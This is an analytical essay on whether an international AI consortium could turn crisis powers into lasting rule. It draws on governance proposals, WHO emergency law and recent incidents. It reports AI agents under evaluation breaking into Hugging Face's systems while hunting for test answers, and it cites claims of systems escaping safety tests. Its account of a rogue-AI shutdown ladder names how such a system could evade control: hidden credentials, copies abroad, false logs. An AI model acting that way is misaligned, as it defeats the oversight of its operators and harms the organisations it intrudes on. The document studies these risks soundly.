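# Emergency governing powers for an international AI consortium after a catastrophe

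## The consortium, the catastrophe and the argument in five steps

An international AI consortium, as proposed, would be run by several governments and would be the only organisation in the world developing "frontier AI", meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. Several of the companies now building such systems aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Advocates hope that a consortium would end the race to AGI and keep any single company or country from controlling it. No such consortium exists, so any claim about how one would behave in a crisis is an inference from other international bodies and from written plans.

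The proposal is meant to give the consortium a monopoly, but that monopoly is also a source of worry. If only the consortium's systems could stop a pandemic, a major cyberattack or an AI system that had escaped human control, governments might let the consortium do things that its founding treaty does not allow, such as directing vaccine factories or entering private computer networks. It might hand those powers back once the danger had passed, but if it did not, an organisation that governments had set up to do research would be giving them orders.

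### Two designs for a consortium

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed one highly secure facility with the sole right to train advanced AI. Signatory states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. The paper suggested a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that computers perform during training. Governments would enforce the limit through the cloud-computing companies that rent out the necessary machines. States that did not join, or joined and cheated, would face export controls on advanced chips.

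Any state could join MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues imagined the United States and China championing the treaty with an initial group of supporters. They expected openness to conflict with security, so they suggested broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most sensitive research. A member state might therefore never see inside the facility. They wrote very little about who would direct it and gave no voting rule. The facility would be permitted to do research, first on making models of existing ability provably safe and on scientific problems such as cures for disease, and only later on general-purpose systems whose economic gains the members would share.

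The emergency measures come from a second paper published the same month. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed that MAGIC maintain monitoring to alert officials to a dangerous AI system, alarms to pass the warning to MAGIC and governments, and a "kill switch" to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. Regulators would rehearse these measures. In one drill outlined for a national government, officials would contact OpenAI and withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes to test whether they could do so.

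Miotti and Wasil were vague about who would control the switch, naming world leaders in one place and national or international regulators in another. The switch only stops AI, so it would help against a rogue model but not against a virus that was already spreading. To fight an epidemic, MAGIC would need a different kind of power from the one its designers had in mind.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a more detailed plan, "Intelsat for AGI". It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, and the plan is named after Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. The plan has nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South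 Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. Other states could buy in later. Forethought would encourage China to join but leaves it off the list of founders because it presumes the United States would refuse.

Members vote in proportion to their shares. The United States holds 52%, the other eight founders hold 15% between them, and countries that obey the rules hold 10%; the remaining 23% is for sale. The United States can therefore pass or block any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. In the main text they also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but the draft treaty in the appendix omits that condition.

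The omission matters because the draft treaty classes amendments to the treaty as major decisions, so the voting rule also determines who could expand the organisation's powers in an emergency. Companies may buy shares but may not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, and could pass a major decision by itself. Forethought can hardly have intended this, since it gives the American share of the votes as 52%.

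The charter would let the organisation contract AI development out to one or more companies, pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and decide when to release the results. The organisation would also approve or refuse outside training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the MAGIC papers. It would judge which non-members were "in good standing", and members would exclude the rest from trade in AI. Countries in good standing would get a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty.

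Forethought's main safeguards are meant to constrain the United States. Half the data centres would be on American soil, so the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If the engineering allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide them among the founders, and at least six of the nine would have to act together to unlock them. The arrangement would be provisional, with a definitive one to follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. The draft has no clause on emergencies, a notable gap given that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a note on how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, a body able to impose its decisions on all states whatever its legal status.

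### How far off a consortium is

As of December 2026, neither plan has been implemented. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside. Miotti and Wasil proposed a timetable in which most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within twelve months of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but no such treaty was signed in that time. The Forethought plan's author calls it closer to work in progress than to a finished publication and does not currently intend to develop it further.

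The nearest thing to a joint developer is a European laboratory that has not opened yet. The French presidency announced in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2 December 2026) that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with the European Commission, would pool public computing capacity and private investment in a new research lab. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. That is little money for frontier AI, since the largest single training run would cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on the trends that Forethought cites. The participants want to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers, which is a much more modest aim than closing those suppliers down.

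Other international efforts of 2026 concern rules, trade or discussion. In July all the members of the United Nations held their first dedicated meeting on governing AI, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Ten days later 29 countries, including China, Russia and Brazil, signed a treaty for a body that China says will promote cooperation and global governance in AI, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). The United States leads Pax Silica, an alliance for the AI supply chain. Washington wanted to widen it into an economic security pact, but EU countries objected to vague definitions and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

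The year's boldest official text proposes much less than a consortium. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, had asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, which would all be founders of Forethought's project, did not sign. Neither did China, France or India.

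Control of frontier AI rests with companies and the government whose laws bind them. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an American export-control decision. Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, confirmed in reply to parliamentary questions that Dutch and European users had lost access because of this domestic decision, and that Europe had no say in it and no way to appeal. A government in that position has an obvious reason to want a share in a consortium, but it is harder to see what would persuade the United States to give one up.

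A catastrophe might come before the consortium and prompt its creation. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, and Forethought worked out its plan in detail partly in case some event suddenly changed political sentiment. If the consortium were created this way, its founders would write the charter during the emergency, and the line between its normal and exceptional powers would be blurred from the start.

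### The catastrophes and the powers they would call for

The argument concerns three kinds of catastrophe. A pandemic may arise naturally or from an engineered germ. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal for limits on AI, lists engineered pandemics among the risks that AI could escalate. A major cyberattack would disable power grids, banks or hospitals in many countries at once. In a rogue AI incident, an AI system acts harmfully outside its operators' control. Small incidents of this kind may already have occurred. Stanciuc reported that, according to the signatories of the September call, capable systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

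In each case a better AI model supplies only part of the remedy, and the model's technical lead creates pressure to give the consortium powers over the rest. A model might design a vaccine in days, but somebody has to test it, make it and give it to people, and a consortium in a hurry could ask for authority over factories, drug approvals and patient records. Against a cyberattack, the model might find the flaw and write a fix, and the consortium might then want to install it on millions of other people's machines without waiting for the owners. To stop a rogue AI that had copied itself abroad, the consortium might want to inspect or shut down data centres in countries that never joined.

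Emergency powers are powers beyond a body's normal legal limits, which the people who use them justify as necessary and call temporary. The worry is about authority of this kind, which MAGIC's founders either never granted or expressly withheld. The kill switch is not an emergency power, even if it is used in a crisis, because the founders would have written it into the charter.

### Five premises

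The argument that such a body could end up governing runs as follows.

1. A catastrophe arises that only the consortium's systems can counter in time.
2. Someone with standing declares an emergency.
3. Governments grant the consortium powers beyond its charter, or the consortium takes them.
4. The powers outlast the catastrophe.
5. What remains is authority that governments cannot take back.

The first premise describes sole capability, which means that only one body has the means to counter a given catastrophe in time. The timing is important because a rival that could produce the same remedy a year later could not save the people who had died by then. In the second premise, "standing" means that others accept the declaration as having legal or practical effect. Neither the MAGIC papers nor Forethought's draft settles who would have standing for a catastrophe outside AI.

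The third premise covers two quite different events. Governments might vote to grant the new powers, or the consortium might start acting without a vote and find that nobody was willing to stop the only organisation with a cure. The fourth and fifth premises are easy to confuse, and much of the argument's force depends on keeping them separate. A power can last for decades after its emergency even though governments could repeal it at any time.

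Each premise can fail even if the earlier ones hold, which limits how confident anyone should be in the conclusion. The probability that all five come true is the product of each premise's probability given the ones before it. For illustration, five steps at 80% each would give about 33%, and five at 50% would give about 3%. Nobody has measured the real probabilities. Anyone estimating them has to assume at each step that the earlier premises have come true, because a catastrophe bad enough to satisfy the first premise would also make governments more willing to hand over powers at the third.

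### An invented case

In a hypothetical example, twelve governments own an AI consortium whose charter allows it only to do research and license the results. Its models are nine months ahead of all others when an engineered respiratory virus begins to spread.

The charter allows the consortium to study the virus, design a vaccine and license the design to any manufacturer, but not to order a factory to change its production, demand hospital records that a government withholds, or close an airport. If the twelve governments do those things themselves on the consortium's advice, the third premise fails. If they let the consortium give the orders for six months and the orders then stop, the fourth premise fails. If the orders continue for years under a power that the twelve could still revoke by a vote, the fifth premise fails.

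All of that assumes the nine-month lead is decisive. A respiratory virus can spread around the world in far less than nine months, so a laboratory that far behind might well be too late. But a lead in AI models is not the same as a lead in vaccines, and good virologists might be able to develop a vaccine with last year's models.

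## Whether only one body could counter the catastrophe

The argument's first premise, sole capability, holds for a particular catastrophe when the world can prevent most of the harm with the consortium's systems but cannot do so without them, even if everyone else works together and uses every other model, laboratory and method they have.

A consortium could be the best body available to counter a catastrophe without being the only one that could. Suppose each person who caught a new virus would pass it to 2.5 others, so the outbreak would shrink once 60% of people were immune. If the consortium's vaccine protects 95% of those who take it and a rival's protects 80%, a government needs to vaccinate 63% of its people with the consortium's or 75% with the rival's. The difference could decide the outcome in a country where many people refuse injections, but most governments could manage with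 either vaccine.

Acting faster than others does not, by itself, make the consortium the only body able to counter a catastrophe either. If attackers need a month to exploit a flaw in banking software, a fix that takes ten days is as useful as one that takes two. Convenience is an even weaker argument. A hospital that already uses the consortium's model may find it a nuisance to change suppliers, but that hardly justifies giving the consortium emergency powers, even if it is a reason to remain a customer.

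These distinctions affect how much the consortium could demand. If it wants control of a country's ports in exchange for its remedy, a government with a slightly worse alternative can refuse, but a government with no alternative has to weigh the demand against the deaths that would follow a refusal.

### The timing test

Let T be the time until most of the harm is done, and r the time the consortium needs to get a working remedy to people. Let L be its lead, meaning how much later the next-best supplier would get a remedy to them. The consortium has sole capability if

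r < T < r + L

In words, the consortium arrives before most of the harm is done, and the runner-up arrives afterward. If the consortium could deliver at once, r would be zero, and the lead would only need to be longer than the time the harm takes.

In the invented case of an engineered virus and a nine-month lead, suppose infections double every 5 days. They would grow about a thousandfold every 50 days, so a thousand infections would become a million by day 50 and a billion by day 100. If growth continued unchecked, everyone would be infected by around day 115. Real epidemics slow down sooner, as people become immune or stay at home, but a rival's vaccine arriving nine months after the consortium's would still be far too late.

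The nine months are decisive only if the consortium's own vaccine comes early enough. If trials and manufacturing took six months, it would arrive at day 180, about two months too late, and nobody would have the capability. Governments would first have to slow the virus by isolating the sick, closing schools and restricting travel, and they can do that without frontier AI.

Suppose they stretched the doubling time to 30 days from the start. By day 180, the thousand infections would have grown to 64,000, and the consortium's vaccine could stop the epidemic there. The rival's vaccine would arrive on day 450, after 33 million infections. That difference is terrible, but the rival could still protect more than 99% of the world's people. By the definition above, the consortium would be the fastest supplier but not the only one, though this distinction might matter little to a government facing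 33 million infections.

Whether a rival could also counter an epidemic depends on the consortium's lead in vaccines, which may be much shorter than its lead in AI models. If the vaccine lead were two weeks, infections that double every 5 days would grow sevenfold in that time. That growth would be serious, but early in an outbreak a rival could still counter the epidemic.

A nine-month lead does not meet the test when the threat unfolds over years. An infection that doubled once a year would grow by about 68% in nine months, so the rival's remedy would arrive long before most of the harm was done.

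### Five tasks and the people who carry them out

Countering a catastrophe involves at least five tasks: detecting it, diagnosing it, designing a remedy, producing and distributing the remedy, and enforcing compliance. The table lists what each task needs besides a capable AI model. The last column is a rough judgement of whether a lead in AI could give one body a monopoly on the task.

| Task | Pandemic | Major cyberattack | Rogue AI incident | Could a lead in AI monopolise it? |
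|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Clinics that take samples | Owners who monitor their networks | Developers and data centres that monitor their systems | Rarely |
| Diagnose | Sequencing laboratories, patient records | Activity logs, copies of the malicious code | Activity logs, access to the model | Sometimes |
| Design a remedy | Virologists, trial volunteers | Programmers who know the software | Engineers who know the model and its hardware | Most plausibly |
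| Produce and distribute | Factories, cold stores, nurses | Software maintainers, network operators | Cloud companies, data-centre staff | No |
| Enforce compliance | Health authorities, courts, police | Regulators, courts | Courts, police, foreign governments | Not lawfully |

In a pandemic, a lead in AI would help most in designing the remedy, particularly if someone had engineered the virus to defeat known vaccines. But design is not always the slow part. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. Trials and manufacturing took most of the time in between. A much better model might shorten those stages too, for instance by finding that a drug already in mass production works against the new virus. Health authorities would still have to allow the drug's use, and nurses would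 have to give it to people.

A software fix for a cyberattack costs almost nothing to copy and needs no factory. The delay comes from checking and installing it, because maintainers want to be sure it breaks nothing else and a hospital cannot restart its machines in the middle of an operation.

A lead in AI capability might matter more against a rogue AI than against a virus, because an AI system can change its plans in response to the defenders, and a weaker model might always react too late. But if the consortium were the only developer of frontier AI, the most dangerous rogue system would probably be one of its own. Governments would then most need the body that had caused the emergency, and they would have to decide whether to trust models closely related to the rogue system to find and stop it.

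### The intrusion at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 offers a small test of whether defenders need the most advanced model. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable research prototype. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July.

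Hugging Face, the victim, handled most of the response itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort real warnings from noise, detected the intrusion. Staff then tried to analyse the attacker's activity with frontier models hosted by other companies. This required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini.

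Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. The defenders ran it on their own machines, which kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. With it, they reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, rather than the days Hugging Face would normally expect. The remedy was ordinary security work. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced passwords and access tokens.

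OpenAI, the company with the stronger models, found out later than Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained the attack, without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI asked for help in revoking some Hugging Face credentials that its own investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

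OpenAI received an earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted it to suspicious activity by its agents, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company had the authority to act on the alert. A consortium with excellent detectors could fail in the same way if the people on duty misjudged what they saw.

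The defenders' model, GLM-5.2, was good but some months behind the best. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it performed about as well on a set of cybersecurity tasks as the most capable models released four months before it. In the institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the institute's estimate that the most capable open models are four to seven months behind. In this case, the lag did not stop the defenders from working out what had happened and removing the intruder.

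It is unclear how far the case applies to a catastrophe. The agents were looking for the answers to a test and were not trying to cause damage. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that they ran their destructive cloud commands in a mode that only simulates the result. They were active for about four days, and a system that meant harm could have done a great deal in that time. Hugging Face also owned or controlled the systems it had to repair, whereas no single defender would own or control all the systems hit in an attack on hospitals in forty countries.

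The incident also shows that access to a capable model can matter as much as its existence. Anthropic had models that might have done the analysis, but its rules kept the defenders from using them. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access. A consortium would need such an arrangement in place before a crisis for outsiders to benefit from its technical lead.

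An effective monopoly would also remove alternatives like GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face turned to, which Z.ai could train because no treaty stopped it. Both MAGIC and Forethought's project could stop outsiders from training models above a set size. If those limits held while the consortium's own models improved, its lead would grow from months to years unless the founders chose to keep a second source of capability. The narrow gaps of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how far ahead a consortium would be after enforcing its monopoly for a decade.

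### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic came closer to holding a defensive capability alone. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. It set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations the model so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirmed that the model was more capable than earlier ones, especially in multi-stage simulated attacks.

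Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

Some of the public bodies that most obviously needed the model had to wait for it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks and power plants, did not have the model in April, although the National Security Agency was using it. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly using it too. CISA had full access by June but no clear guidance from the White House on what to do with it, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

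European institutions waited about as long. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reported that Mythos had found flaws in software used by European banks and governments, yet no European institution could see the findings. Finance ministers and the European Central Bank pressed for access, and Commission officials flew to San Francisco. The EU's AI Act does not let the EU force an American company to share a model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had offered access at the start of June to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would be the first EU body to get it. The two sides were still negotiating the conditions.

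Anthropic was not entirely free to decide who could use Mythos. The White House opposed its plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). In June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The latest version, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is still available only to organisations the company has vetted.

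Whether Anthropic was the only one with the capability depends on the size of its lead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

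Those figures compare each model with the trend, but the timing test depends on the gap between Anthropic and its nearest rival. Subtracting one estimate from the other suggests a gap of about four months, but the intervals overlap and the calculation ignores the difference in release dates. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

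Defenders depend more on finding flaws than on exploiting them, and the evidence of a lead in finding them is weaker. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI cautions that the rise may largely reflect the partners' sudden spending on the search. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. In curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. In general, though, it seems to produce fewer false alarms than earlier models, which saves human reviewers a lot of time.

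Repairs took longer than discovery. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of repairs to 97, or 6%, according to its public dashboard, as quoted on Openwall's security mailing list (Openwall, 2026). This figure makes the maintainers look slower than they were, because Mythos had been in use for less than two months and, as Anthropic explains, finders conventionally keep a flaw private for up to 90 days to allow time for repair. Even so, Anthropic described checking, reporting and repairing flaws as the new bottleneck.

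A lead of several months would easily outlast a cyberattack that did its damage in days, but finding flaws helps most before an attack, when there is still time to install the fixes. Once an attack is under way, defenders also need to diagnose it, and Hugging Face did that without the leading model. Anthropic looks like the best available helper, and probably the fastest, for most of the cyberattacks that existing AI could cause, but the case that it is the only one is much weaker.

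### Cutting the power to a rogue AI

Enforcement is the task where skill in AI helps least. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report, examined what would happen if the United States had to stop an escaped AI system by cutting off its electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. They arranged the possible responses as a ladder of six rungs:

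1. The developer, or the firm that deployed the system, detects the problem. This fails if the system hides its activity or nobody is watching closely enough.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the system and revokes its credentials. This fails if the system has accounts that no human knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. This fails if copies are running on other people's machines.
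4. The data-centre operator shuts down the facility. The operator may refuse or be unreachable, and a court order takes time.
5. Network companies cut the facility's connections under compulsion. There are many of them, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit.
6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts the electricity. This fails if backup power keeps the facility running or the system moves to computers abroad.

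A consortium that was the world's only developer of frontier AI would be well placed on the first three rungs, and it would also control the fourth in its own data centres. Its difficulties would begin with copies outside those data centres. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a rogue system could operate in many more places than could have produced it, and those places are smaller and harder to spot.

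Colgan and colleagues give the example of a medium-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The adapted agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends its owners false logs. The original developer has no control over the agent or the hardware.

In that example, a more capable model might help investigators trace the machines, but it would not give them the right to enter the building. Cutting the mains supply might achieve little, because in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, investigators would realistically have to go to court. An international consortium would have neither courts nor police, so it would be worse placed than the American government,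 whose powers Colgan and colleagues found too slow.

This reassurance is weaker for the worst catastrophes, when the law might restrain the consortium least. Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system because officials facing a threat to civilisation might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Locked doors and diesel generators would still be as much of an obstacle as before.

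A consortium with the best hacking model in the world might also not need anyone to give it access. It could break into a data centre's control systems and shut the centre down remotely, or install a security fix on millions of computers without asking their owners. In a cyberattack or a rogue AI incident, a lead in AI could therefore supply some of the practical control that network operators and police normally have. That control would not make the action legal, and using it in another country could violate that state's sovereignty. Hacking would be less useful in a pandemic, since people have to be vaccinated in person.

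### Being needed and being entitled to rule

Even if a consortium passed the timing test, people would not necessarily have to obey it. A useful comparison is Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, after an American export-control order barred only foreign nationals from using the models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the order a probable misunderstanding and criticised how the government had made it, but the company complied by disabling both models for every customer.

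Mythos 5 was one of the most capable defensive tools in the world, but the state could still tell Anthropic to suspend it. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, a former White House cyber official said the suspension would cut short an early period in which security teams were experimenting with AI in cyberdefence. Anthropic later restored the model to a set of American organisations after the government approved.

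The comparison is imperfect because there was no catastrophe that day. A government would think much harder before switching off the only source of a vaccine. A consortium might also be harder to command than a company, since it would answer to several governments that could disagree. Still, the episode shows the difference between bargaining power and a right to rule, which the argument tends to conflate. An indispensable organisation has bargaining power, but to be entitled to rule it would also need authorisation from those who must obey, limits on what it may order, and somebody with the power to hold it to account.

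Necessity justifies some claims on other people. If only one surgeon in a town can perform an urgent operation, the hospital should give her a theatre and the staff should follow her instructions until the operation is over, but it does not follow that she should run the hospital. Similarly, if only the consortium could design a vaccine, it would have a strong claim to virus samples and test results. To justify giving it command of airports, its supporters would have to show both that the airports had to close and that governments could not close them on its advice.

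The best argument for letting the consortium give the orders itself is speed, and the strength of that argument depends on the catastrophe. When infections double every 5 days, each day that ministers spend considering the consortium's advice adds about 15% to the number of infections, and a week multiplies it by 2.6. Leaving decisions with elected governments therefore does real harm, but the harm is tolerable if a cabinet can meet overnight. A rogue AI that copied itself to new machines within minutes would leave no time for a cabinet meeting, so governments might have good reason to let the consortium disconnect certain machines without asking first. This would justify giving the consortium power over only those machines, and only for those minutes.

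## Who declares the emergency, and on what evidence

If the consortium were the only body able to stop a catastrophe, governments would have a reason to give it new powers, but someone with standing would still have to declare an emergency. The word "emergency" can mean a fact, such as a virus killing people, which is true whatever officials call it. It can also mean a legal status, which exists only once someone confers it and which changes what other people may or must do.

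Before the swine flu outbreak of 2009, 22 European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine if a pandemic was declared. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared one on 11 June. According to *WHO decides on the exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014), this directly activated eleven of the contracts, and governments had to buy large stocks that they never used. The declaration created these obligations even though the virus had not become more dangerous.

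An emergency declaration can also come too late. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an international emergency until August, by which time more than 900 people had died.

### Schmitt's sovereign and the Roman dictator

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, opened his *Political Theology* (1922) with the claim that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. He used "exception" to mean a danger so extreme that the state suspends its normal law to meet it. He reasoned that legal rules presuppose normal conditions, and that no legislature can list every future danger or the steps needed to end it. Somebody therefore has to decide, without a legal rule to settle the question, that conditions have stopped being normal. Schmitt's sovereign decides both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it.

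If Schmitt was right, the consortium's charter would be a poor guide to who held power over it. It would be more useful to ask whose announcement of an emergency other people would act on.

In the Roman Republic, the Senate usually advised that the state needed a dictator, and one of the two consuls, the chief magistrates, then named another man to the post. The dictator held command for up to six months, and by custom he was expected to resign sooner if he finished the job. The consul lost power by making the appointment, because the dictator outranked him, so he had little reason to exaggerate the danger.

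Rome's arrangement lasted for centuries, but it depended on dictators being unable to ignore the Senate. Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC and Caesar took it for life in 44 BC, and both had armies that nobody in Rome could resist. A consortium with the only remedy for a plague might be similarly hard to resist, even without soldiers.

The Roman design is compatible with Schmitt's reasoning. Even if Schmitt is right that no rule can specify in advance when an emergency exists, a rule can specify who decides and bar that person from receiving the emergency powers. The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter, in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), treated this separation as a basic condition for keeping emergency rule constitutional. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen suggest applying it to international organisations by requiring a committee of member states to declare the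 emergency before the organisation's executive can choose the measures.

### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

The WHO has the most developed procedure of any international body for declaring a health emergency. Its members rewrote the procedure in 2005, after the organisation had exceeded its mandate in fighting SARS, a deadly form of pneumonia. The rules, called the International Health Regulations, work roughly as follows.

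1. A government assesses an unusual health event with four questions. Is the impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO can also use reports from other sources.
2. The WHO's head, the Director-General, considers whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". This means an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The Director-General consults the government of the country where the event is happening.
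3. The Director-General picks an Emergency Committee from a roster of experts. The committee gives its view on whether there is an emergency and what the WHO should recommend.
4. The Director-General makes the final decision and issues temporary recommendations, which do not bind governments.
5. The Director-General also decides when the emergency is over, again after hearing the committee.

The committee only advises. When it considered mpox in July 2022, nine members opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one anyway.

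In June 2024 the WHO's members agreed to amendments that add a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency". An event qualifies only if it is already an international emergency and involves a communicable disease. The disease must have spread widely within several countries, overwhelmed their health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. The event must also require rapid, equitable and stronger international action involving the whole of government and society. The Director-General also decides whether an event meets these criteria.

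The amendments took effect in September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, including the United States and Italy. The United States then left the WHO in January 2026. A declaration in the new tier therefore has no formal standing in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

The Director-General makes both of the decisions that the Romans separated. This is tolerable partly because the office has little power to enforce its decisions. The WHO has no police and cannot make a government close a school. Its influence depends on governments being willing to follow its lead, but it can still be considerable. In a survey that Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen cite, 17 of 27 European governments ranked the WHO's pandemic alert as the second most important trigger for ordering swine flu vaccine. A consortium that could withhold the vaccine itself would have much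 more influence.

### The emergency trap

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen think that emergency powers tend to produce more emergencies, a process they call the "emergency trap". When people come to see a problem as a threat to global security, an international organisation gains discretion to deal with it. Once the organisation has a standing power to declare emergencies, it can declare the next one more easily. Its leaders also face more pressure to act on doubtful threats and have an institutional interest in extending their reach. National governments face similar temptations, but parliaments, courts and the press watch them more closely.

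Their main evidence is the swine flu declaration of 2009, the first under the revised rules. In early May, without public discussion, the WHO removed the phrase "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from the description of a pandemic on its website, so the definition required only worldwide spread. In June it declared a pandemic, although the flu was no more severe than an ordinary seasonal outbreak. It kept the names of its Emergency Committee secret until August 2010. Many of the members turned out to have close ties to drug companies that had profited. A later review found no direct evidence that the industry had influenced the decisions.

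The case shows that an organisation can change the test for an emergency while deciding whether to declare one. It is weaker evidence that the new powers caused the declaration. By mid-April Mexico had confirmed more than 60 deaths, unusually many of them among young adults, so a cautious official with no interest in expanding the WHO might well have declared an emergency too.

The WHO's later record doesn't suggest that it became eager to declare emergencies, so even if the trap is real, the WHO evidently avoided it for long periods. It declared eight emergencies in the about fifteen years to the end of 2024. Its committee on Middle East respiratory syndrome met ten times between 2013 and 2015 without advising a declaration. The committee on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo advised against a declaration three times before advising one in July 2019.

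Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen also applied their ideas to the 2014 Ebola outbreak in a blog post. Jasper Finke, a law professor in Hamburg, replied in Völkerrechtsblog's *The limits of emergency mechanisms* (2014). He pointed out that "emergency" can mean rules agreed beforehand that limit what officials may do in a crisis, or the opposite, a freedom to do whatever seems necessary. He thought the WHO's regulations were mostly the first kind because they set out a procedure and criteria, though their soft language leaves the Director-General a good deal of freedom. He wanted members to strengthen these rules rather than let the WHO act as it saw fit.

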